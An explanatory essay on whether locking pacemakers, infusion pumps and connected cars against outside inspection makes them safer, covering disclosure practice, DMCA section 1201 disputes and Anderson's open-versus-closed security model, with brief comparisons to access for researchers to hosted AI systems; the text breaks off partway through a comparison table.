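# Does restricting outside inspection make deployed AI safer? Evidence from pacemakers, infusion pumps and connected cars

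## What it means to lock a system against inspection

Software controls pacemakers, hospital infusion pumps and modern cars, and their makers have mostly kept it closed to outsiders. They have done so partly for commercial secrecy and partly in the belief that secrecy protects users, since an attacker who cannot study a device should find it harder to misuse. Companies that run AI systems must now similarly decide how much to let outsiders examine products already in use. More than a decade of public evidence from the older devices helps show whether secrecy does protect users.

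A locked system is one whose code, design or internal workings outsiders cannot readily examine, whatever the obstacle. If they can examine these lawfully and in practice, the system is inspectable. An outside researcher is someone who examines a system without working for its maker or taking the maker's direction.

### Firmware, flaws and fixes

Firmware is software built into a device to run its hardware. Most of the definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *firmware* also include storage in the device's own memory chips. In a pacemaker, for example, the firmware controls which wireless commands the device will accept.

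A flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its maker or user did not intend. In *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described three flaws that MedSec, an outside firm, had found. The worst could let a person near a patient send unauthorised commands to the pacemaker.

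A flaw's severity is how much harm it could do and how easily, usually scored from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* currently rates scores below 4 as low, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as high, and 9 or above as critical. Among the pacemaker flaws, the one that allowed unauthorised commands scored 7.5, one that could run down the battery scored 5.3, and one that exposed patient information scored 3.1. The database's staff warn that the score is "not a measure of risk", and the scores they assign don't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how an attack would affect a particular hospital.

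A patch is a change to software that removes or limits a flaw. Abbott's patch for its pacemakers was new firmware, which a clinician could install in about three minutes without removing the device. Fortune (2017) put the number of devices in the recall at 465,000. Patching a device that keeps someone alive has its own dangers. In its advisory, CISA listed complete loss of function among the possible results of the update, and suggested that patients who depend on pacing have it done where staff could pace the heart by other means. Sometimes the remedy is a new device. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists alerts on its *Cybersecurity* page, advised users of certain Medtronic insulin pumps to replace them.

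In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. When flaws in Fresenius Kabi's Agilia infusion system became public in December 2021, for instance, the FDA's alert could refer hospitals to corrected versions from the maker. By contrast, the FDA says that it and Hospira became aware of flaws in Hospira's infusion pumps in 2015 after an independent researcher had released information about them.

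The agreed delay often causes trouble. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University brokers reports between finders and makers. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that if the maker does not answer or the two cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish once the proposed period runs out. People in the field used to call the practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's guide, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, drops the phrase because makers called it irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, while finders called it irresponsible to take so long over the patch.

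Exploitation means using a flaw against real users, so a demonstration does not count. Official wording can make this difference unclear. CISA wrote of the Abbott pacemakers that exploitation "has been publicly demonstrated", but the FDA knows of no patient injured or killed through any of the flaws on its list, and of no one deliberately targeting a device in clinical use.

### Four ways to keep outsiders out

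The most familiar lock is technical. A maker can encrypt the firmware or build the hardware to resist tampering, so that a researcher must spend time and money before the examination can start. The amount varies considerably. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, remarked that outsiders can often reverse engineer hardware (work out its design from the finished product) "with surprisingly little effort".

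Law can have much the same effect. The main anti-circumvention law in the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, generally forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including computer software, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* explains. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions, so the legal restriction can loosen or tighten without any change to the device. In the current round, the office proposed in October 2026 to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That exemption drew enough opposition that its supporters must argue for it again.

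Courts can also stop researchers from reporting flaws they have already found. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting the flaws in cash-machine systems which Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The effort backfired, as the researchers published in the days before the hearing and readers downloaded their technical report more than 110,000 times.

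Makers can also restrict inspection through contracts, which they can enforce without going to court. A customer accepts terms of service that prohibit certain kinds of testing, and the maker closes the account of anyone who breaks them. The best-documented examples come from AI services. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records complaints that researchers who broke the terms risked suspension, or bans that extended to their email addresses, internet addresses and credit cards.

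Finally, a maker can keep the product on its own servers. Customers send requests and receive answers but never hold a copy to take apart, and the maker can change the system during a study without announcing it. Changing copyright law does little about this. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study whether AI systems are trustworthy, and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended against it. She accepted that the research mattered but found that the obstacle was the platform owners' control of their closed services, which an exemption would not change. The Librarian of Congress agreed, adding in the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) that the section 1201 process was "ill-suited" to settling basic policy on new technologies.

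Inspecting an AI system can mean anything from black-box access, which is sending it questions and reading the replies, to white-box access, which is examining its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computations inside it. Anyone can download and study the weights of an open-weight model, but the maker of a hosted model decides who gets more than black-box access.

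In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson argues that under ideal conditions openness makes no difference to security in the long run. He writes that open and closed systems "differ simply in the difficulty in finding and fixing a security vulnerability", a definition that covers all four kinds of lock. By this definition, published source code is only one of the things that make a system open. A product is barely closed if any competent student could decipher its secret code, and one with public code is still not very open if nobody may lawfully test or repair it. Few products are entirely open or entirely closed. In December 2021, for example, the FDA warned of a flaw in Log4j, open-source software for keeping activity records that makers of otherwise closed medical devices had built into their products.

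The definition doesn't specify who finds inspection harder. Encryption slows thieves and honest researchers alike. Laws and terms of use mostly slow people who intend to obey them, so a legal lock can make a flaw much harder to find for people who would report it but hardly any harder for people who would exploit it.

### Number, severity and harm

Locking a device might make it safer by reducing the number of flaws, their severity, or the harm that people suffer from them. Each effect is a separate question, and answering one does not answer the others.

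Closing the code after engineers have written it doesn't remove any flaws. Locking can change the number of flaws only by affecting how many the maker learns about and fixes, or how carefully programmers work in the first place. Anderson suggests that programmers may take more care if they expect strangers to read and comment on their code, which would be an argument against locking.

A system with fewer flaws can be less secure if those flaws are more severe. Schryen (2011) compared 17 widely used software packages in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* and argued that one flaw giving an attacker full control of a system probably matters more than ten that only let an unauthorised user read something. By that reasoning, a pump with one flaw that changes the dose is worse than a pump with ten that reveal its serial number.

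Harm also depends on events outside the device. Somebody has to find the flaw, want to use it, and act before the patch arrives, and the patch itself may injure a few patients. The argument for secrecy is most plausible here, because it can hold even if its proponents concede a great deal on the other two questions. A locked pacemaker could have more flaws than an inspectable one, and worse ones, and still hurt fewer people as long as attackers didn't discover them. Whether it does depends on how long the flaws stay hidden from attackers and whether the maker learns of them first.

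### Why a short list of flaws proves little

A count of a device's flaws can include only those that someone has found and made public. Detection bias is the error of taking a low count to mean the device is safe when few people have looked for flaws.

An invented example gives an idea of how large the error can be. Suppose two infusion pumps each leave the factory with 100 flaws. Outside researchers examine the first pump until they know of 40. The second pump is locked, few people bother with it, and the search stops at 5. A hospital comparing the two published lists would conclude that the locked pump was eight times safer. Now let both makers patch every flaw they know about. The first pump has 60 left and the second has 95, so the hospital has picked the pump with more remaining flaws. Reading the lists more closely would not have helped, because a pump that truly had 5 flaws, all of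 them found, would produce exactly the same list as the one with 95 still hidden. (Whether the 95 go on to do more harm than the 60 is a separate matter, since the lock may hinder attackers too.)

Something similar happened with the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Anderson recounts that hardly anyone outside the payment industry paid attention to them for some 20 years. Then researchers started looking and published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more followed soon after, and he judged that the technology had become largely ineffective, although the processors themselves had not deteriorated.

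The FDA's list of alerts is similarly easy to misread. It has two entries for 2013 to 2016, fifteen for 2017 to 2022, and one since, from January 2025. Changes in how many people were searching for flaws, and in what the agency chose to publicise, could produce this pattern even if medical devices became no more dangerous around 2017 and no safer afterwards.

Severity scores are also distorted, but in a way that makes secretive makers look worse. When a company announces a flaw but withholds details, the National Vulnerability Database's staff assume the worst, and they give a flaw with no published details at all a 10.0. A closed product can therefore have few listed flaws but high severity scores, and both the count and the scores are little evidence of how secure the code is.

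A fair comparison would need products that do the same job and are similar in size and complexity. People of similar skill would need to have searched both for flaws to a similar extent. The comparison would also need data on exploitation, since flaws that nobody uses and flaws that injure patients look alike in a database.

These conditions are hard to meet even for ordinary software, where researchers have far more evidence. Schryen chose packages that let him compare open and closed products with the same function, and noted that many programs have no such counterpart. He still lacked reliable figures on the size of most packages and on how attractive each was to people hunting for flaws, and his data could not include flaws that their finders had kept secret.

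Exploitation is probably the hardest of these to measure in medical devices. The FDA relies on reports, which are compulsory for manufacturers and hospitals and voluntary for clinicians and patients. People can report an attack only if they suspect that a pump giving the wrong dose isn't simply broken. The agency's statement that it knows of no injuries is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks but weaker evidence against rare or subtle ones. No study of pacemakers, infusion pumps or cars appears to meet all three conditions.

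## The case for restricting inspection and the case for permitting it

No study has settled whether locked devices are safer, so makers and researchers have argued about how attackers, engineers and companies are likely to behave. They argued at length in 2014 and 2015, when the U.S. Copyright Office considered exemptions from section 1201 for research on vehicle software and on networked medical devices. Carmakers opposed the vehicle exemption, while patients, researchers and digital rights advocates supported both exemptions. The Librarian of Congress granted limited exemptions in October 2015.

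### Why makers want to keep outsiders out

People who publish a flaw can't control who reads about it, so an account that helps an engineer repair a device may also help a criminal attack one. Opponents of open-source software made much the same complaint about public code in the early 2000s. Anderson quotes them without sharing their conclusion, but he also observed that most network attacks at the time used flaws that were already public and that makers had already patched, so attackers evidently do read published research.

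Some supporters of inspection act on the same belief. Jerome Radcliffe, a security consultant with type 1 diabetes, gave a talk in 2011 about flaws in his own insulin pump. The Coalition of Medical Device Researchers (2015), a group of patients and researchers, attached a statement from him to its comment to the Copyright Office. He wrote that he had kept the technical details unpublished to protect patients who used the pump.

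Publication matters more because patches are often delayed, in many cases for good reason. Makers delay because a patch costs money to test and distribute, and customers delay because an update can stop a critical system from working. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Delays are likely to be worse for implants and cars. Patients with the Abbott pacemakers had to visit a clinic for the update, and many car owners in 2015 had to go to a dealer.

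Supporters of restriction argue that publishing a flaw creates a period of danger, because attackers know about it before every owner has installed the patch. They say this period lasts longest for products whose failure can kill. Coordinated disclosure shortens it, since the maker can have a patch ready on the day of publication, but patients still have to go to a clinic to have the patch installed.

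Makers also worry about what people will do with software once they can read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in its *Comment of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, asked for a vehicle exemption that covered changing code as well as copying it, because researchers sometimes test a repair by writing new code into a car. The carmakers' trade group, the Auto Alliance, said in a later filing that the US Environmental Protection Agency had opposed a research exemption because it would make the ban on tampering with emissions controls harder to enforce. The filing also quoted the FDA's warning that an exemption for medical devices could create "regulatory confusion" for the agency, manufacturers and outside developers who modified the devices. In the Auto Alliance's quotations, both agencies were worried about enforcing their rules, and neither cited an injury.

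Device makers have pressed the safety argument hardest in a dispute over repair. The trade association AdvaMed joined a lawsuit against the DMCA exemption for repairing medical devices, which it said lets unregulated firms "hack into life-saving medical devices". Its fellow plaintiff represents makers of CT and MRI scanners and is part of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). NEMA (2024) argued that copyright protection ensures that approved technicians carry out the repairs. They reason that someone who doesn't know how a machine works may alter it in a way that injures the next patient, and that no regulator supervises that person. Ritti (2025) reported in *Briefing complete in revived dispute over DMCA medical device repair exemption* that the groups were still fighting the exemption in court in March 2025.

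But repair and inspection carry different risks. A technician changes a machine that will go back to treating patients, whereas a researcher can study a spare one on a bench. The danger of unskilled repair is therefore a reason to control who may put altered software into use, but a much weaker reason to stop people from reading a device's software. The distinction has exceptions, since some patients study the devices they are wearing. According to Kerwin, a lawyer for an association of independent equipment servicers, the FDA later advised that even for repair, it did not share the makers' view that an exemption would jeopardise the safety of devices.

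The makers' remaining argument is that they already test their products. After the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed in 2015 that an attacker could control a car remotely over the internet, EFF wrote that carmakers had told the Copyright Office that independent research was unnecessary. EFF said the carmakers also claimed a legal right to stop it, even when researchers only looked at code in their own cars. The licences for the OnStar and Ford Sync systems forbade reverse engineering.

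EFF's opponents could make a stronger version of this argument than EFF's summary suggests. A maker's engineers have the source code, design documents and test equipment, and they know what each part is supposed to do, so an hour of their time should uncover more than an hour of an outsider's. A company can also pay people to check the dull parts of the code that volunteers avoid.

A good tester needs more than access, though. Anderson reports that evaluators paid by the maker are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release, from competitors to research students. He adds that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then somebody else quickly finds several new bugs. Carmakers had also dismissed earlier warnings from outsiders by arguing that an attacker would need physical access to the car. That argument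 no longer held after the 2015 demonstration.

### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Researchers usually answer the makers that attackers will find a flaw sooner or later, so it is better for somebody honest to find it first. The security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He wrote on a mailing list that June that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect any break-ins to result. Attackers can use the flaw only if they find it themselves or somebody discloses it.

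Publishing a flaw prevents more harm than it causes only if p × S is greater than D, where p is the chance that attackers find the flaw independently while the product is still in use, S is the harm they would then do with a flaw that nobody is defending against, and D is the harm they would do after publication to people who haven't installed the patch. The case against publishing therefore depends largely on p being small.

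Anderson gives an extreme example in which finding and patching flaws does very little to protect a system. The system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An attacker can use any of them, so finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, so the chance of having found the one the attacker is using is also about 0.1%. The next attacker will still need only about 1,000 hours to find another. The patched system is hardly any harder to attack than before, and systems without the 1,000 patches are now much easier to attack.

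Rescorla also looked for evidence that finding flaws leaves fewer to find. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, as they would if the number remaining were barely shrinking. This does not show that the rate is constant, particularly when the data are poor.

Andy Ozment, another security researcher, thought the data were poor, and in 2005 he tried to improve on them. He worked out the ages of the known flaws in version 2.2 of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, and tested several statistical models against them. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the number of undiscovered flaws was falling. He warned that the result was not conclusive, because models that assume no such decline might also fit.

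His next study, *Milk or Wine*, written with Stuart Schechter, covered fifteen versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. *Milk or Wine* found that 62% of the flaws people reported had been in the code since the start of the period. It also found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported these old flaws had fallen. However, anybody can read OpenBSD's code, and the supply of flaws may hardly shrink at all in a locked device that few people examine.

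Depletion and rediscovery are separate questions, and Ozment used different data to study rediscovery. In Microsoft's security bulletins, he found 14 flaws that more than one person had discovered independently, just under 8% of those listed. The sample was small, and in his dissertation Ozment claimed only "strong anecdotal evidence" that independent rediscovery occurs. The true share may well have been higher, because the bulletins don't include discoveries that attackers kept secret.

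There are good reasons to expect different people to find the same flaws. They use similar tools and read the same publications, and Anderson notes that experienced testers concentrate on recently added code. Some flaws are also easier to find than others. When a member of the mailing list objected that, in his long experience, finders' discoveries overlap, Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

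Later research gave his side some support. RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept private and estimated that each had about a 5.7% chance per year of being discovered by someone else. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's announcement as saying that these flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, so disclosing them might give only modest protection.

The case for publication is stronger for products that stay in use longer. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, publishing a flaw is worthwhile over a single year only if secret attacks would do more than 17 times as much harm as attacks after publication. If that rate holds steady, the chance of rediscovery over ten years is about 44%, and secret attacks would need to do only a little more than twice as much harm. Pacemakers and cars often stay in use for that long. A pacemaker also runs far less code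 than a desktop operating system, so it probably has fewer flaws, and fixing one removes a larger share of them.

RAND's figure comes from ordinary software and counts rediscovery by anybody, whereas p covers only attackers. *Taking Stock* (2017), which also tried to estimate rediscovery, makes a different recommendation, that policymakers more rigorously examine the costs of keeping flaws secret. On the whole, Ozment's reply weakens the claim that rediscovery is too rare to matter, but it doesn't establish that publication is usually safer. Which choice is safer also depends on S and D, which neither he nor Rescorla measured for medical devices or cars.

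### Why researchers want to look inside

Much of the case for openness goes back to military codes. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should assume the enemy knows how its cipher system works, so that security depends only on the key. Users can quickly replace a leaked key but not a leaked design, which is the same in every copy of the product and known to everyone who helped build it. An attacker who learns a pacemaker's secret design from one device therefore knows it for every device of that model.

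EFF applied this reasoning to cars, citing NIST's advice that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. One of its examples was a vehicle immobiliser, which prevents a car from starting without the right key. Researchers told Texas Instruments that they had worked out the immobiliser's secret algorithm and found it vulnerable. The company released a replacement that was also secret. According to EFF, outsiders could not tell whether Texas Instruments had fixed the underlying weakness or had only delayed further attacks by using a longer key.

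Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for somebody designing a device, but it is less helpful once a maker has ignored it. Suppose thousands of patients already carry an implant that accepts commands from anyone who knows the right format. For now, the secrecy of that format is most of their protection. Although the maker should never have relied on it, publishing the format tomorrow would endanger the patients. So the principle supports letting researchers examine the implant and tell the maker what they find, but it doesn't show that they should publish immediately.

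Supporters of open-source software go further and expect openness to improve the code. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote an influential 1998 essay on open-source development, claimed that with enough people looking, every bug becomes easy for somebody to spot. Elias Levy, who ran the security mailing list Bugtraq, replied in 2000 that most people who could read the code never do, and that many users assume someone else has checked it. Anderson similarly objects that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually receives, and that volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them. They are unlikely to study an obscure smartcard driver as hard as a hostile government might.

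A possible answer is that a large community probably includes a few people who will do almost any work for little or no pay. Medical devices are an unusually clear example because some of the people who depend on them are engineers with a strong personal reason to inspect them. Radcliffe studied the type of pump that kept him alive. Such users make Raymond's claim more plausible for pumps and implants than for most software. The claim requires only a few motivated readers, but nothing ensures that they will examine every model.

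Inspection can also find defects that can cause harm without an attacker, and secrecy offers no protection against those. The Coalition of Medical Device Researchers argued that ordinary bugs and design mistakes were a greater danger to patients than hacking. It cited research that counted more than a thousand recalls of software-based medical devices between 1999 and 2005 and attributed hundreds of deaths to software failures. EFF made a similar argument about cars, citing a fatal crash that a jury in 2013 had blamed on a defect causing unintended acceleration. If most of the harm comes from accidents, restricting inspection would leave most of it in place even if it stopped every attacker. The numbers don't show how many of these failures outsiders would have caught, but they suggest that the makers' own testing missed many of the underlying defects.

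The researchers' coalition called stronger technical protection, such as encryption, a welcome development for patients, but it objected to a legal side effect. Many manufacturers had previously left their code and data unprotected, so researchers could study them without bypassing any protection, and section 1201 did not apply. Once a manufacturer added encryption to keep attackers out, a researcher who bypassed it risked breaking the law, so the protection became harder to check lawfully.

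Before studying his pump, Radcliffe asked EFF's lawyers what he could safely examine, and he left the firmware alone because of the legal risk. He guessed that the firmware accounted for about 40% of the places where something might be wrong. He still found serious flaws in the rest. An attacker willing to break copyright law could have examined the whole pump, including the firmware.

Karen Sandler, a lawyer and the executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, made the argument as a patient. She has a heart condition that puts her at high risk of sudden death. When doctors prescribed a defibrillator, an implant that delivers a shock to correct a dangerous heart rhythm, she called three major manufacturers several times to ask whether she could review its source code. The only representative who would discuss it told her that everything she could be told was on the FDA's website,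 and an engineering team never returned her messages. She had the device implanted anyway because waiting was too dangerous.

In her statement for the coalition, Sandler objected mainly to her dependence on the maker. If the software has a fault, she must wait for the company to admit it and decide it is worth fixing, and she cannot arrange a repair if the company loses interest or goes out of business. She also pointed out that she is not a typical defibrillator patient. While she was pregnant, her device shocked her twice unnecessarily, and her doctors had to recalibrate it. A company that ranks faults by how many customers they affect may not fix one that mostly affects pregnant women.

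Her case is stronger on this dependence than on safety. Recalibration dealt with the shocks, and nothing in her account shows that reading the code would have prevented them. She also wrote that security experts agree that free software, which anyone may inspect and change, is generally safer over time, but that claim was contested and needs its own evidence. Her experience does show that the person at greatest risk from a defect had less access to the software than anybody at the company, and no way to get a second opinion on it.

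Another patient in the coalition, Hugo Campos, wanted only to read the data from his own defibrillator. The device recorded data about his heart and its own condition and sent them to the manufacturer, which reported to his clinic, but he had no access himself. Some of the readings can give early warning that a device is malfunctioning and may deliver a needless shock. The objections to publishing flaws have little force against this kind of request, since a patient can read data from his own implant without telling attackers anything about other people's implants.

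### Who pays when a device fails

Whether makers can be left to find and fix flaws themselves depends partly on how much of the resulting harm they would have to pay for. Suppose a repair costs a maker $10 million and would prevent $30 million of harm to patients. If the maker expects to pay for only a fifth of that harm, through lawsuits and recalls, the repair saves it $6 million. The maker is then $4 million better off leaving the flaw alone, although the repair would make society as a whole $20 million better off.

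Now suppose a researcher plans to publish in three months, and the maker expects to lose $5 million in sales if it has no patch by then. The repair now saves the maker $11 million, so it goes ahead. (The figures are invented.) The economic case for letting outsiders inspect and eventually publish is that publication moves some of the cost of a flaw from users to the company that can fix it. EFF also expected carmakers to check their code more carefully before selling it if they knew outsiders would read it.

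Anderson's experience with security companies fits the theory fairly well. He describes makers who kept quiet about bugs and shipped patches only when forced to, for example by television coverage, perhaps because a patch would undermine earlier claims that the product was completely secure. Secrecy also makes it easier to avoid blame. A smartcard may contain parts and software from half a dozen companies, many of which try to pass liability to one another or to the customer. If nobody outside can see how the parts work together, it is hard to prove whose part failed.

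The threat of publication doesn't always produce a repair. At least one company that Anderson's team had warned spent the whole agreed delay arguing about which department was to blame. In another case, makers assured customers that the published attacks were unimportant, and the customers did nothing. Publicity may also draw money towards the flaws that make the best news stories, though the coalition thought ordinary bugs injured more patients than hackers did.

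Makers of cars and medical devices also have more to lose than many software companies, because regulators can press for recalls and injured people can sue. The incentive argument is therefore weaker for them than for a company that can disclaim all liability in its terms of use. How much weaker depends on the share of the harm they pay for, which is probably small for flaws that nobody can trace to the maker.

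### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of this argument turns on four factual questions, and the history of actual devices can help with each of them.

One question is whether locked devices had fewer serious flaws. If makers' own testing was good enough, outsiders who managed to open a device should have found few. Miller told the Copyright Office that every vehicle system he had examined was vulnerable to some type of serious attack. That damages the carmakers' position, although he chose which systems to examine and had no similar open car to compare them with.

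The case for restricting inspection also depends on who finds flaws first. Keeping researchers out doesn't protect people from attackers who already know about a flaw, but it may protect them if attackers mostly wait for researchers to find flaws. Evidence that attackers used flaws before anyone published them would favour permitting inspection.

The sides also disagree about whether makers fix flaws without outside pressure. One could test this by measuring how long companies take to patch a flaw after learning of it, and comparing flaws that outsiders threatened to publish with those they didn't. The comparison would probably be unfair to makers, because a company that quietly finds and fixes its own flaws leaves little public record of it.

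Finally, the two sides disagree about whether publication has led to harm. If publication creates a period of danger, attacks should become more common afterward and decline as owners install the patch. Car thefts leave police reports and insurance claims, so a rise in them should be fairly easy to detect, but attacks on implants would be much harder to spot.

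## Why locking might make no difference: Anderson's theorem and the software data

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that opening a system to outside inspection makes no difference to its security in the long run, because it makes flaws easier to find for attackers and defenders equally. Both sides in this dispute assume instead that inspection helps one group more than the other.

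The result holds only under ideal conditions, and Anderson did not claim that real products meet them. He compares it to the economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money on average. When European governments auctioned mobile-phone spectrum, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. The theorem was still useful because it identified the conditions that mattered. Anyone who believes that a particular pacemaker is safer locked or open should be able to say which of Anderson's conditions it does not meet.

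### How testing lowers the failure rate

Engineers who work on safety-critical software have known for decades that they must test a large program for at least 100,000 hours if it is to run for 100,000 hours on average before an ordinary bug makes it fail. Bishop and Bloomfield proved in 1996 that this was the worst case under standard assumptions. Anderson and two colleagues later showed that it was also roughly what to expect.

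This is because testing first removes the flaws that are easiest to find. After a day of testing, a flaw that shows up every ten minutes is almost certainly gone, while one that shows up every billion hours almost certainly remains but is so rare that it hardly affects the failure rate. After t hours of testing and repair, most later failures come from flaws that show up about once every t hours.

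A flaw that shows up r times an hour has a probability of e^(−rt) of surviving t hours of testing. It therefore adds r × e^(−rt) to the expected failure rate, which is largest when r is 1/t. Suppose the program has about as many flaws that show up once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on. Their contributions then add up to a total failure rate of about K/t, where K is higher if the code was worse before testing began.

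The same formula applies to security if "failure" means only a security breach. K/t is then the chance that an attacker's next hour of searching succeeds, and t/K is how long an attacker should expect to search.

### Making flaws harder to find

The search-difficulty factor, λ, is how many times harder it is to find a flaw in a locked system than in an inspectable one. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software, though AI tools may have lowered it since.

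If testers have examined a product with K = 1 for 10,000 hours, an attacker should expect to search for 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If the maker then locks the product, with λ = 5, the failure rate falls from K/t to K/(λt), or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 per hour, and the attacker should expect to need 50,000 hours. The lock has made the product five times safer, as supporters of restriction would expect.

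But in that example the testers finished before the maker locked the product. If it was locked from the start, the testers found only as much in 10,000 hours as they would have found in 2,000 hours with full access. An attacker with full access would then need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw. But the attacker faces the same lock, so the search takes five times as long, or 10,000 hours. This is the same as for the open product, because the two factors of 5 cancel.

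The two products are equally hard to attack, but the locked one still contains many flaws that testers would have removed from the open one, and only the lock keeps attackers from finding them quickly. If the source code leaks, or a new tool makes the lock useless, the expected search time for the locked product drops to 2,000 hours, while the open product remains as hard to attack as before.

### Who does the testing

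Most products fall between these extremes, since a maker's engineers have full access and outsiders don't. In an invented example, employees test a product for 2,000 hours with full access, outsiders test it for 50,000 hours, and λ is 5.

If the product is open, all the hours count fully and the failure rate is K/52,000. If it is locked, the outsiders' 50,000 hours count as only 10,000, which with the employees' 2,000 makes 12,000 hours of testing with full access. Locking also slows the attacker by a factor of 5, so the failure rate is K/60,000. The locked product is slightly safer because locking slows the attacker but not the employees.

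Now suppose the lock is partly a legal one, and the law deters 90% of outside testers but no attackers. The remaining 5,000 hours of outside testing are equivalent to only 1,000. The product has had the equivalent of 3,000 hours of testing in total, and its failure rate is K/15,000, about 3.5 times what it would be if the product were open.

Locking starts to do harm well before a maker loses that many outsiders. In the model, locking gains the equivalent of (λ − 1) times the hours of inside testing, which comes to 8,000 hours here, and loses the outside hours it deters. Locking this product therefore makes it less safe if it deters more than 8,000 of the 50,000 outside hours, or 16%.

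A purely legal lock is even worse. If anyone can read the code but the law keeps away nine-tenths of honest testers, the attacker isn't slowed, and the failure rate is K/7,000.

The same arithmetic can also favour makers. Anderson had large commercial products in mind, for which tens of thousands of outside testers soon outweigh a few dozen employees, even if λ is as high as 100. Many medical devices have far fewer outside testers. If we reverse the invented figures, so that employees test for 50,000 hours and outsiders for 2,000, the open product has a failure rate of K/52,000 and the locked one has a rate of K/250,000, even if every outside tester gives up. A company that tests its pacemakers thoroughly, and whose devices few outsiders would examine, could use the theorem to defend locking them. It would have to show that an hour of its employees' testing is as effective as an hour of an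 outsider's, and that the lock slows attackers fivefold.

### What breaks the symmetry

The theorem assumes that a product has enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately. None of these assumptions is quite true, and Anderson lists many reasons why one side may have an advantage.

Makers don't fix flaws immediately. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) covers 13 organisations, most of them large American technology firms, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. In the months before they gained access to a new AI model, they fixed within 90 days only 28% of the flaws that outsiders reported to them through one coordinator. The formula K/t doesn't describe the danger between the discovery of a flaw and its patch, and openness can help attackers during this time.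 When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, it may be easy to check whether it works on Linux by reading the source code, but much harder to check Windows by testing it.

Repair costs can give a maker a legitimate business reason to keep its source code secret. If it gives the code to outside testers, they find flaws faster, and its engineers have to fix many more of them. According to the theorem, the product ends up about as hard to attack as it would have been without the extra work. Keeping the code secret, however, leaves the product's security dependent on that secrecy.

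Software also keeps growing, and new code brings new flaws, possibly as fast as repairs remove old ones. A product's security may therefore depend more on how quickly its maker adds features than on whether outsiders can read the code. Anderson suspected that this favoured open projects, because commercial firms add as much complexity as they can get away with, while volunteers more often write what they need. The open-source OpenOffice, for example, lagged several years behind its commercial competitors in features.

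Flaws are often related, so finding one makes it easier to find the next. This made the banks' cash-machine processors less secure once researchers began to look at them. Related flaws can also help defenders, because a programming tool that catches one common mistake can remove a whole class of flaws.

K may differ too. Anderson mentions that programmers take care when strangers will read their work, and that graduate students, who tend to be among the better programmers, contribute a lot of the labour on open projects. Commercial programmers work to deadlines, and he reports that Microsoft would let through more severe bugs as a release date approached if they were hard to fix.

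An hour of testing is also more effective when the tester is hostile, and the number of hostile testers can change suddenly. In the early 1990s Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. A pump or a car could attract similar attention overnight for reasons unrelated to its code.

Anderson tried to estimate the combined effect of code quality and testing by comparing Windows with Linux. Each had about fifty reported flaws a year in the early 2000s, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If more users mean more testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The comparison is weak evidence because most users never look for flaws.

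Finally, the model leaves out the incentives of makers and users. Anderson writes that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while. Makers had little encouragement to patch these flaws until outsiders also began exploiting them. Users may leave it to one another to report bugs. The economist Hal Varian showed that when security depends on everybody's combined effort, people do less than would be best for the group, although security still improves as more people join in.

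### Comparing open and closed software

Many effects work in opposite directions here, and only data can show which matter most. Schryen's comparison of 17 software packages is the most useful source. He chose eight open and nine closed products of six types, took their known flaws from the National Vulnerability Database as it stood in January 2009, and searched makers' websites and other sources for patches. The table shows five of the possible pairings, with the closed product first.

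| Closed / open product | Known flaws | Average days between disclosures | Flaws scoring 7 or more | Flaws still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 / Firefox 2 | 74 / 167 | 13 / 5 | 46% / 37% | 66% / 20% |
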